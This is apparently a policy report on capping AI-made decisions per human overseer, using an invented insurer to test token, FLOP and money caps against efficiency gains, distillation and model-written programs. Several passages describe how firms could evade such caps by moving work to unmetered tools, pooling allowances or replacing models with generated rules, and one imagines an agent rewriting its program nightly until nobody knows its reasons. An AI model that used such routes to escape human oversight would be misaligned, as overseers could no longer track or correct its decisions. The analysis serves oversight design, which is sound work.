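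The $1,500 limit may explain little of this. Medisetty credits engineering changes and writes that Uber introduced live cost counters and automatic alerts "to avoid imposing strict caps". Rogelberg reports that Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, also denied that restricted access was the reason costs had fallen. Medisetty's post describes one shared budget across the coding tools, while Lung had described separate budgets, so Uber may have redesigned its limits over the summer. Gurman was still giving the older figure in November.

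Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports that Uber caps sessions at 400,000 tokens, but this also does not cap the total tokens a session can use. Medisetty describes software that condenses the conversation history once it reaches that length, after which the session can continue.

Medisetty breaks Uber's spending into six terms:

spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

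A turn is roughly one instruction from the user and the work that follows. Uber wants the first two terms to grow and looks for savings in the rest. For example, engineers had agents run database queries inside a script, so the model no longer had to read every intermediate result. This cut one query from 1,431,594 tokens to 900. The company counts it as a success that agent use grew so much while spending stayed flat, but a regulator who wanted AI decisions to stay in proportion to the number of responsible people would consider it a failure.

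The rest of the evidence is weaker. The Walmart and Apple reports rely on anonymous sources, and the interviews come from companies that volunteered to talk, many of them at a conference for buyers of data and AI software. Huang and colleagues also sell forecasts of AI spending to investors, and conclude that the limits pose no serious risk to that spending. The Copilot trick is an anecdote, with no estimate of how many people used it. Companies changed budgets, default models and caching in the same months, and nobody compared similar teams with and without a limit. None of these accounts includes a count of the decisions AI made before and after. They show that people find ways around a limit, but not how often, or how much useful work a limit prevents.

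### From an employer's limit to a legal one

An employer that limits its staff's token use pays for the tokens and measures them, so it wants accurate measurements. Under a legal cap, the insurer would itself be limited and would benefit from low readings. It could move whole claims processes to unmetered tools, as employees did with their drafts. Suppose claims rise by 20%, so that AI triages 60,000 a day at 2,000 new tokens each and investigates 6,000 at 25,000 each. That takes 270 million new tokens, 30 million more than the 240 million allowed by a cap of 1.2 million per overseer. If the insurer moved a third of the triage to a chatbot on a flat office subscription that nobody meters, recorded use would fall to 230 million, and the insurer would comply with the cap even though AI was making 20% more decisions than before.

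A company can also correct a bad measure quickly, as Amazon did when it dropped KiroRank. A regulator would have to amend a rule, and firms could exploit the loophole until it did.

Most company limits apply to one person, but the agency Dept caps whole teams, and the finance company in Gergely's interviews was arranging a common pool for its heavy users. Pooling suits an employer because most staff use so little, but it could defeat the purpose of a cap per overseer. If 180 of the insurer's overseers used 1 million tokens a day each, the other 20 could use 91 million each without the firm exceeding its 2 billion. A legal cap would have to apply to each overseer's own systems as well as to the firm's average.

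The greatest difference is that an engineer gives Claude Code a task and usually looks at the result, while an overseer answers for the insurer's claims systems and may never see most of their decisions. Uber now has both kinds of work. Medisetty reports that automated agents, rather than people, start a growing share of Uber's agent sessions to review code, sort alerts and fix faults. People review some of this work, and the automated agents have budgets separate from those of employees. If the insurer copied Uber's limits on staff, it would restrict what its overseers spend on their own tools but not the systems that handle 50,000 claims a day.

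Uber already records what its automated agents do, including how many reviews they post, how many alerts they sort and how often engineers reverse a change. A firm with records like these can count many of its AI-made decisions without estimating them from tokens, and a regulator could ask for the counts.

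## Adjusting the cap as models become more efficient

Uber's engineers cut the tokens used by one agent query by a factor of about 1,590. Most efficiency gains are much smaller, but each one lets a fixed token allowance cover more AI decisions per overseer. A regulator who wants to hold that number steady has to keep lowering the allowance, and needs to know by how much.

### Four kinds of gain

Inference becomes more efficient in four ways. Chips get cheaper, so a dollar buys more computation. Models need fewer operations per token, for example because they activate fewer of their parameters. They need fewer tokens per task, because they reason more briefly or the software running them has them reprocess less text. They also produce better output with the same number of tokens. The unit of the cap determines which of these gains loosen it.

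| Gain | Money | Chip-hours | FLOP | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | Loosens | Loosens if each chip is also faster | No effect | No effect |
| Fewer operations per token | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens | No effect |
| Fewer tokens per task | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens |
| More ability per token | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |

The last row is indirect because better output changes how many cases a person still judges without changing how many an allowance covers. Suppose the insurer's letters, which staff now correct before posting, become good enough to send unread. Token use stays the same, but every letter that commits the firm to something becomes an AI-made decision. Lowering the allowance is a poor remedy because each letter still takes as much inference as before.

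Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The performance figures come from specification sheets, and actual performance can differ substantially.

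The amount of compute a chip-hour cap allows depends on the speed of each chip, regardless of its price. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the peak performance of the company's 2016 P100, so a chip-hour limit that ignored chip generation would have loosened by about that much in a decade. Some of the speedup comes from lower-precision arithmetic. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that hardware support for lower-precision number formats raised performance per dollar by up to a factor of ten.

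### Three estimates of falling prices

Most researchers measure efficiency through prices, since providers publish those but keep their compute secret. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the price of a given benchmark score falls. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, taken from archived pages of the comparison site Artificial Analysis for April 2024 to November 2025. They then used a regression to separate the effect of time from that of the score. Their main sample excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score.

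The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and by a factor of 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, it fell by an estimated factor of 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval includes a price rise. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall as a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

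To estimate how much of the fall in prices comes from algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. Their prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on science and 4.7 on mathematics. Dividing by about 1.4 to account for cheaper hardware leaves a factor of roughly 3 a year. They call this algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that covers every gain except cheaper chips, including better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation. The estimate depends on counting only the best-value models. With every open-weight model included, the science price fell by a factor of 1.2 a year before the hardware adjustment, and the interval is consistent with no fall.

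*The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI by Emberson and Roodman (2026), found a faster fall of about 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks, which Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists as competition mathematics, research-level mathematics, science questions, chess puzzles and puzzles from unfamiliar games. The cost includes the number of tokens each model used as well as the price per token. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report by Roodman and Bye (2026), gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 could reach it for 30 cents a question in January 2025, and just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents.

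*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks prices across the whole market instead of following the cheapest model. Zhu estimated each model's ability from benchmark scores, then used a regression on 21,024 list prices to track the price of a token at constant ability. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%), while the prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all the decline came from better models entering the market at close to the price of the models they surpassed. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and there was no measurable fall from January to July 2026.

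Zhu's three estimates of how the price per completed task changes over time differ even in direction. Zhu multiplies each model's price by the output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. The price rises by about 36% a year in the series that starts in April 2025, more than doubles each year in the one that starts in September 2025, and falls by about 38% a year in the one that starts in March 2026. The 95% intervals for all three annual changes include zero. Zhu reported a per-task result in the first version of the paper but withdrew it in the revision. The main weakness is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The series also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so Zhu concludes that they cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure.

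### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the studies assume different buyers. Emberson and Roodman assume one who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Gundlach and colleagues' main sample comes close to this, and when they add models that were poorer value, the yearly fall shrinks from 5.3 to 3.8 on science and from 11.7 to 7.0 on mathematics. An insurer that has to test a new model on its own claims before switching will save money later than either estimate implies.

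The choice of performance level can matter even more. An older analysis by Epoch AI found that the token price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. On the science exam, Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold annual fall for their highest-scoring group of models and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis index falls about 73-fold a year.

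The price of a given performance level also falls more slowly as that level ages. On Roodman and Bye's figures, it falls by 66% a quarter when the level is new and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest, but did not test, that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Models have been able to sort routine insurance claims for some time, so the price of triage is probably falling at the slower end of these ranges.

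None of these studies measures compute. A price includes the seller's margin, which shrinks when competitors arrive and can turn negative if a provider sells below cost to win customers. On the mathematics benchmark, the price fell by a factor of 11.7 a year for all models and 4.7 for open-weight ones, which suggests that shrinking margins may account for a factor of up to 2.5. On the science benchmark, that factor is only about 1.2.

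Average prices also fall when buyers choose cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending management company, showing that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Over the last few weeks of that period, frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53% to 45%. A spending cap set in March would have covered 1.7 times as many tokens by September, partly because firms had moved to weaker models.

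Price lists also weight different kinds of tokens very differently from the compute they use. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured the cost of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Output was about 3% of the tokens and slightly over half of the cost. If the provider halved its output price, the work would cost about a quarter less with no change in tokens or compute.

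The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall faster than the task's price. Epoch AI compared two models that reached the same score, eight months apart, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The later model used about 5 million output tokens, down from about 43 million, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token cost more. A fixed token cap would have allowed more than eight times as much of this work, while an estimate based on price would have put the increase at about threefold.

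### Longer reasoning and agents

Firms can also use these gains for longer reasoning instead of saving the money. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model at any given time on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even though the price per token generally fell. In their example, prices fall tenfold but the next 1% of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, so the best result costs ten times as much. On the science exam, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

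Agents add to this, and by April 2026 they accounted for more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter. Semafor's *Why companies are penny-pinching on tokens*, an opinion piece, argues that agent software works best with frontier models and that results improve as a firm uses more tokens. But progress doesn't depend entirely on spending more. Redwood Research found that the length of task AI systems can complete doubled about every three months, even when it counted only models that cost less than a set fraction of a human's pay, and however strict that limit was. Redwood warns that AI systems may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the result look better than it is.

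Growth in tokens per task counteracts the efficiency gains under a cap, because the same allowance covers fewer claims if the insurer lets its agents reason for longer. But the insurer could return to quick decisions at any time, and could then make far more of them than when the regulator set the cap. The regulator should therefore adjust the cap according to the inference a decision needs, which is usually less than what firms choose to use. A regulator who looked only at average tokens per decision might wrongly conclude that the cap needed no adjustment, or even that it was too strict.

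### The adjustment formula

The basic adjustment divides the allowance each year by an efficiency factor:

allowance next year = allowance this year ÷ g

Here g is the factor by which the inference needed for a decision of the same quality falls each year. If g is 3, a decision that took 9,000 tokens last year takes 3,000 this year, so the allowance also falls to a third. After t years the allowance is the original divided by g^t. If the regulator leaves the allowance unchanged, the number of decisions it covers is multiplied by g^t.

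| g | Source of the figure | Decisions an unadjusted cap admits after two years | Allowance that keeps decisions steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 2.2 times as many | 45% of the original |
| 1.7 | Price per token at constant ability (Zhu) | 2.8 times | 36% |
| 3 | Algorithms (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9 times | 11% |
| 5 | Price of a score, lower figure (Gundlach and colleagues) | 25 times | 4% |
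| 10 | Price of a score, higher figure (Gundlach and colleagues) | 100 times | 1% |
| 13 | Price of a score (Emberson and Roodman) | 169 times | 0.6% |

Errors in the yearly adjustment also compound. If the regulator divides the cap by 13 each year and the true factor is 3, after two years the cap allows about a nineteenth of the intended number of decisions. If the regulator divides by 3 and the true factor is 13, the cap allows about 19 times the intended number.

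The factor must be in the same unit as the cap. For a money cap, it should reflect the whole fall in price, including thinner margins and cheaper chips. For a FLOP cap, it should reflect only the savings in arithmetic, for which the nearest available figure is the factor of about 3 from Gundlach and colleagues. For a token cap, it should reflect only the fall in tokens per task. The FrontierMath comparison is a single case, on problems where nearly all the tokens are reasoning. By contrast, a model triaging insurance claims still has to read the file, however good it becomes. If 1,600 of a triage's 2,000 new tokens are the claim itself, perfectly efficient reasoning could save at most 20%.

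Ignoring that floor leads to absurdly small allowances. An allowance of 1.2 million tokens per overseer per day, divided by 13 each year, would fall to 42 tokens after four years, about enough for two sentences. Dividing by 3 each year would leave about 15,000 tokens, enough for seven triages.

The formula also assumes that the regulator wants to keep the number of decisions steady. An allowance based on how much an overseer can read could stay the same, because people's reading speed does not change. If a triage shrank from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, an overseer could read twice as many triages in the same time, but each would contain less of the model's reasoning. Each overseer's allowance would cover twice as many claims, and people would still read the same share of them. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about people losing influence over decisions is a reason to keep the number of decisions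 steady, while the aim of catching faults is a reason to keep the amount each overseer reads steady.

### Ways to adjust the allowance

The simplest method is to write a schedule into the law, such as halving the allowance every January for five years. Firms could plan for it, and nobody would need to measure anything. But the evidence doesn't show a steady rate of improvement for a schedule to follow. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat and then doubled, and Zhu's index fell sharply in 2025 and then stopped falling. A schedule would have been too lenient in one year and too strict in the next, and the error from a wrong factor would compound until legislators revisited the schedule.

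Testing systems on the same set of reference tasks each year would replace the guess with a measurement. For insurers, the set might contain 500 old claims whose correct outcomes are already clear. Testers would find the least inference, counted in the cap's unit, with which any system on sale settles 98% of them correctly. The factor g would be last year's figure divided by this year's. The FrontierMath comparison was a measurement of this type on one set of problems.

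The choice of tasks would affect the answer, as Zhu's audit of the benchmarks behind the price index shows. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test for this gave results consistent with newer models having seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one method it reduced the yearly factor from about 2.1 to 1.4. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that developers may also train models specifically for the tests. A regulator would have to keep the claims secret and replace them regularly, measuring old and new baskets side by side for a year to link the two. It would also have to measure token use again every year, since carrying one count back over earlier months made Zhu's figures per task unreliable. Basing g on the cheapest system on sale would give a stricter cap than basing it on the system a typical insurer uses. Using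 typical systems would avoid punishing firms that are slow to switch, but would give them less reason to update.

Regulators could also change the cap whenever they judged it out of date. Training thresholds work this way in the EU, where the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure. In California, the department that reviews the definitions each year can only recommend changes to the legislature. Discretion lets regulators respond to surprises, such as a new type of model that no basket covers, but they may act too slowly. If efficiency triples each year, a cap left unchanged for two years will allow nine times as many AI decisions by the end of that period.

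Another option is for the cap to expire each year unless the regulator renews it with a new number. Aguirre's metered licences, which users would have to keep renewing, would do something similar in hardware. The law would need a default in case the regulator misses the deadline. If the cap lapsed or stayed at the old number, firms would benefit from delaying the renewal. If the allowance automatically fell by a fixed factor, they would have a reason to supply the data for a better factor. A regulator could combine this with the basket by using the measured factor when it is ready and the fixed one when it isn't.

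None of these methods would work indefinitely. Aguirre proposes that his caps be "adjustable as appropriate" without saying how, and he admits in Keep the Future Human that they will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. As chips get faster, his limits would apply to ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips. Better algorithms might require lower limits or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. He defends the caps as a way to gain time. Better algorithms would cause these problems sooner for a cap per overseer, because an insurer's work already needs so little compute.

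### The insurer after two years

The insurer's 50,000 triages and 5,000 investigations use 225 million new tokens a day. Its daily cap is 1.2 million per overseer, or 240 million for the firm. Suppose a triage takes 1,600 tokens of reading and 400 of writing, an investigation takes 15,000 of reading and 10,000 of writing, and the writing, which includes reasoning, falls by two-thirds each year. All these figures are invented.

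After two years, writing takes a ninth as many tokens, but reading takes as many as before. A triage takes about 1,640 tokens and an investigation about 16,100, so the same work needs 163 million tokens a day. Overall efficiency improves by a factor of 1.38 over two years, or about 1.18 a year, even though g for writing alone is 3. The table shows the allowance under different adjustments.

| Adjustment | Per overseer per day | Whole firm per day | What it covers |
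|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 240 million | All present work and about 4,800 more investigations |
| Basket of insurance claims | 868,000 | 174 million | All present work, with the same margin as before |
| Divided by 3 each year | 133,000 | 27 million | About a third of the triage |
| Divided by 13 each year | 7,100 | 1.4 million | About 860 triages |

With no adjustment, the insurer could nearly double its investigations, which loosens the limit but by far less than the ninefold increase the formula gives when g is 3. Dividing the cap by 3 each year would do much more harm, because the insurer would need about 1,220 overseers for the work that 200 do now. Of the four options, the basket comes closest to keeping the original limit, provided its claims resemble the insurer's own mix of triage and investigation.

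Even the basket has a drawback. Suppose the insurer wanted the better models to keep reasoning at their present length and reach more accurate decisions. It would still need 225 million tokens a day, which would take about 260 overseers at 868,000 tokens each. The adjusted cap would require 60 more people to decide the same number of claims more accurately.

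## Distilled, small and locally run models, and decisions by ordinary software

An annual test on a set of reference claims would measure the systems on sale, but an insurer can also train its own small model to copy a large one, or have the large model write a program that settles claims without using the model. Copying can cut the compute per decision by a factor of ten within days, and a program can cut it to almost nothing.

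### How a small model learns from a large one

Distillation means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Suppose the insurer wants a cheap model for triage. It collects 100,000 old claims, has a model the size of Kimi K2.6 triage each one, and saves the answers. It then trains a small language model that can already read ordinary text on those claims and answers. For each claim, the student predicts the teacher's answer token by token, and the training software adjusts the student's parameters slightly to make that answer more likely. After several passes through the data, the insurer measures how often the student's verdict matches the teacher's on claims it kept out of the training. The insurer then no longer uses the teacher for triage.

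Some versions of distillation also use the probabilities the teacher gave to the answers it did not choose. If the teacher put "pay" at 55% and "look further" at 45% for a claim, the student is trained on that near-even split as well as the answer "pay". Providers of closed models don't always release these probabilities, but the answers alone are enough to train a student.

Training the student takes little computation. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many operations as producing the prediction, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025). Suppose the student has 3.2 billion parameters and trains on each claim three times. The teacher writes 400 tokens per triage, including its reasoning, while the student writes only a verdict and a short reason, in 20 tokens. With these invented figures, and ignoring attention,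 the teacher's answers take 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP and the training another 9 × 10^18. Each triage then takes about 10^13 FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10^14. At 50,000 claims a day, the insurer saves more computation than distillation used in under four days.

The student reads the same claim as the teacher and picks one of the same three verdicts, and the payment system acts on the result in the same way. The student also tends to repeat the teacher's systematic mistakes, since it trained on them.

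A triage now takes about a twelfth of the arithmetic, but it still uses 1,620 tokens, down from 2,000, because the student model has to read the claim. Distillation would therefore weaken a token allowance much less than it would weaken a limit on FLOP, chip time or money. However, most of the 380 tokens removed were reasoning, so an overseer checking a verdict has less information to work with.

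### How much ability survives

Most public evidence compares models of different sizes, which is not quite the same as comparing a student with its own teacher. DeepSeek's V4 family allows a fairly clean comparison of sizes. According to NVIDIA, V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V4 Flash has 13 billion, and the smaller model's uses include chat, routing and summarisation. Flash played considerably worse in the board games, scoring 42.9% to Pro's 60.4% in the same harness, and used 28% more tokens per move.

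Models restricted to limited hardware show a similar loss. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. In its hardware chart, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one graphics processor (GPU) scored 40, 23 points below.

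The losses can be uneven. Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in an independent British test of cyber skills, and in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, which suggests that distillation could explain both gaps. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude, but that this is "nothing close to the whole story" because the model is also very large. The policy analyst Dean Ball also thinks distillation alone can't explain the results, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

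The insurer needs the student to do only one task. A student that plays board games badly and can't find software flaws may still sort claims nearly as well as its teacher, because its training examples cover that work. General benchmarks therefore probably overstate how much performance the insurer would lose by using the student. The insurer would get better evidence by testing the student on held-out claims, though this would measure only how often the student agrees with the teacher, and both could be wrong.

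### Sending easy cases to a small model

A firm can send easy cases to a small model and hard ones to a large model, which is called routing. The insurer could use a simple program that routes claims by type and amount. Or it could use a cascade, in which the student tries every claim first and passes to the large model any claim for which it gives its best verdict a probability below, say, 90%.

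In a cascade, the inference per decision depends on how many cases are hard. Suppose the student passes one claim in five to the teacher. The average triage takes 2,020 tokens, slightly more than when the teacher did everything, because both models read the hard claims. It takes only 28% as much FLOP as the teacher-only triage. After a storm, when there are more unusual claims, the student might pass on two in five. Tokens per triage would rise by 20% and FLOP per triage by 71%, although the insurer would still make one decision per claim.

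An inspector who knew only the total would read this as a jump in the number of decisions. Separate totals for each model would help, as long as the insurer reported how many claims went through both. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, quoted in Tom's Hardware, says the decision to pay for closed models depends on the workload, not the organisation. If he is right, firms normally mix models in this way, and a single conversion rate for each firm will rarely be accurate.

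### How many agents the same chips could run

Epoch AI's estimate of how many agents the world's AI chips could run at once depends heavily on the model. *Economic impact of AI* summarises the report, by Jason Li, and gives 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains the method. High-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck in making AI chips, so Li and Bye used projected shipments of it from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could build, in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model.

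With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 times the top of the frontier range and 58 times the bottom. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, the lowest of the five models in Epoch AI's chart. Li and Bye also cite an estimate that the United States has 100 million knowledge workers. If those workers split the world's agents equally, each would oversee between a third of an agent and 1.7 agents with frontier models, or 19 with V4 Pro.

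A regulator who converted compute into agents at one fixed rate would be wrong by a similar factor for some firms. A chip-hour cap meant to give each overseer ten frontier agents would allow about 110 to 580 agents running V4 Pro. V4 Pro isn't a small model, since it has more active parameters than Kimi K2.6, so a small model distilled from a larger one could widen the gap much further.

The rate also changes as hardware improves. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the number of agents that all AI chips sold could support grew 4.6-fold, while the chips' total computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the test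 workload, in which each agent has 262,000 tokens in the cache and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. The two growth rates differ because this work depends more on memory than on arithmetic. When Epoch AI checked its index against Kimi K3 on a GB300, the measured throughput was about half the modelled figure.

These estimates count sessions, not decisions. One agent running all day might investigate a handful of claims or triage thousands, so the number of decisions per chip is even more uncertain than the number of agents per chip.

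### Open-weight models and local hardware

A firm can distil from any model whose outputs it can get, though some providers' terms forbid it. Open-weight models make this easier, and the firm can also run them on its own machines. How soon they match the closed models that firms rent determines how soon a firm could move a given task. Recent estimates range from about three months to seven:

| Source | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
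|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Time taken to reach an earlier top score | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| thezvi, July 2026 | Overall judgement of Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

The first row comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The third row covers only cyber tasks and comes from a British government body's tests, reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. That body found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag has shrunk. Mozilla's figure agrees well with the others, though Mozilla campaigns for open models and based the figure on a curve it fitted to METR's measurements of task length.

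The lag is a poor guide to what a firm can run in its own office, because the best open-weight models are very large. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight GB300 chips, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more. Tom's Hardware mentions one exception, Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which fits on a single chip, but that chip is Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip. "No one is running these models on their devices," said Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box. He expects them to run on rented infrastructure. On OpenRouter, the five models that processed the most tokens in June 2026 were all open-weight, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, though they did not lead in the number of requests.

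At 4 bits per parameter, V4 Flash needs about 142 gigabytes for its parameters, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, while the insurer's student model needs 1.6 gigabytes. To triage 50,000 claims a day, the student would have to average about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, 0.6% of the speed that Aguirre's conversion assigns to one H100. A single office computer with a good graphics card could do this, and no cloud provider would have a record of it. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage, and reviews work by other researchers who argue that restricting open-weight models without governing hardware would only move the risk elsewhere.

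### Software that a model writes once

Suppose the insurer goes one step further and asks a coding agent to study the old claims and write a program. The program pays any windscreen claim under £600 if the policy is active and the customer has made no other claim that year, refuses claims on lapsed policies, and sends the rest to a person. Writing it takes 7 million tokens, which averages 7 per claim over a million claims. Running it uses no tokens, as with the search program in the board games.

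Nobody judges the individual claims, so whether the program's decisions are AI decisions depends on what counts as the AI's output. On a narrow reading, the AI's output is the program, and ordinary software decides Mrs Patel's windscreen claim. Insurers have used rules like this for decades, and nobody would call the program AI if a claims manager had written it.

The problem with the narrow reading is that a firm can turn almost any AI verdict into software. Suppose the insurer sorts claims by 10 types, 50 price bands and 20 customer groups, for 10,000 combinations. It asks the large model for a verdict on each, at 2,000 tokens apiece, and stores the answers in a table. This uses 20 million tokens once, about a twelfth of the insurer's daily cap. From then on, a computer looks up each claim in the table. These decisions are AI-made by any fair reading, because the model produced every verdict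 and nobody judges the claims. But a short program that gave the same answers would treat every customer exactly as the table does. A distilled student model is like the table, since it is also a fixed set of numbers derived from a large model's work.

Whether a person judged the rule matters more than who wrote it. A program of 10,000 tokens takes about 20 minutes to read at the speed assumed for overseers, and a claims manager could spend a day testing it on old cases. If she understands it, changes what she disagrees with and adopts it, the decisions are hers, much as her written instructions to staff would be. If she approves it without reading it, the decisions are AI-made, just as they would be if she approved four hundred cases in a morning without opening them. This test requires more of a firm than Keep the Future Human, which stops tracing compute wherever a human makes a significant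 change to the input. Under that method, carelessly rewriting a paragraph might stop the count, but reading the whole program carefully and finding nothing to correct would not.

A token cap fails whether or not the program's verdicts count as AI decisions. If they count, the insurer makes 50,000 AI decisions a day with no tokens, and the regulator must count decisions some other way. It must also find out who wrote each program and who read it, which no one can tell from the code. If they don't count, the insurer can avoid the cap on triage by having its models write programs to do it. Some of that would be welcome, because a short fixed rule is easier to inspect than a model. But an agent could also rewrite the program every night to fit the day's results, and within a month no one at the insurer would know the reasons for its refusals. A sensible rule would treat each new version as a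 decision and require a named person to judge it before it takes effect.

### Remedies for small models

One remedy is to count the teacher's computing towards the student. Keep the Future Human does this for training: a distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model that supplied its data. Its inference measure, Output Compute, doesn't help here because it includes the training total. A version that counted only inference would add the 200 million tokens the teacher used to label old claims to the insurer's total, but spread over a year of triage, that is 11 tokens per claim, too few to matter.

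The regulator could instead count each of the student's decisions as 2,000 tokens, the number the teacher uses. This would restore the original limit, but only if the regulator knew how many decisions the student had made, and then it would no longer need tokens to estimate that number. It would also have to know which model was the teacher, which is hard to establish from outside, as the disagreement over Kimi K3 shows.

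A law can also cover distilled models explicitly. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Later amendments changed the act's definitions, so the clause is better treated as a possible design than as current law. It could cover a developer that copies a frontier model's general abilities, but it would miss the insurer, whose 200 million teacher tokens would cost about $320 at the prices assumed for the windscreen claim, less than 1/15,000 of the threshold.

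Weighting by capability looks more promising at first. Watson's *Beyond Compute* proposes scoring AI systems from 0 to 10 on 13 dimensions and adding up the weighted scores. Training compute counts for 7%, inference compute for 9%, and autonomy and emergent capabilities for 11% each. A model whose inference compute score fell from 10 to 0 would therefore lose only 0.9 points. Distillation would not hide a model from this score either, because Watson lists it under algorithmic efficiency, which adds to the total.

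But Watson's score measures how capable a system is, and a cap per overseer has to be based on how much the system decides. If each token counted in proportion to the model's score on a general index, a model scoring 40 would get about 1.6 times as many tokens as one scoring 63. The weaker model probably makes more mistakes, so its overseers should read more of its work, but the larger allowance would let them read a smaller share. Weights based on the insurer's own kind of claims would avoid this for a student model that handles those claims well, but a program that uses no tokens would still count as zero at any weight.

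Regulators will also want a floor below which a model is exempt, so that a bakery doesn't need to register the small model that sorts its email. Keep the Future Human proposes a similar exemption from strict liability, under which developers of models that are weak, narrow, passive or far below the compute caps could return to ordinary liability rules, usually after an approved safety case. This makes sense when the concern is a powerful general system. Under a cap per overseer, it would exempt the insurer's distilled triage model, which is small and narrow but decides 50,000 claims a day. A floor based on the number of people affected would exempt the bakery and still cover the insurer, but regulators would again need to count decisions.

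### The insurer's triage on a distilled model

The table shows how many overseers the insurer needs for its 50,000 triages and 5,000 investigations a day. It compares the cap of 1.2 million new tokens per overseer per day with an equivalent FLOP cap, converted at the large model's 64 billion operations per token. In every row, the number of claims is the same and the large model still does the investigations.

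| What triages the claims | Triage tokens per day | Overseers under the token cap | Overseers under the FLOP cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 100 million | 188 | 188 |
| Student, passing a fifth to the large model | 101 million | 189 | 128 |
| Student alone | 81 million | 172 | 111 |
| Program written by the large model | 0 | 105 | 105 |

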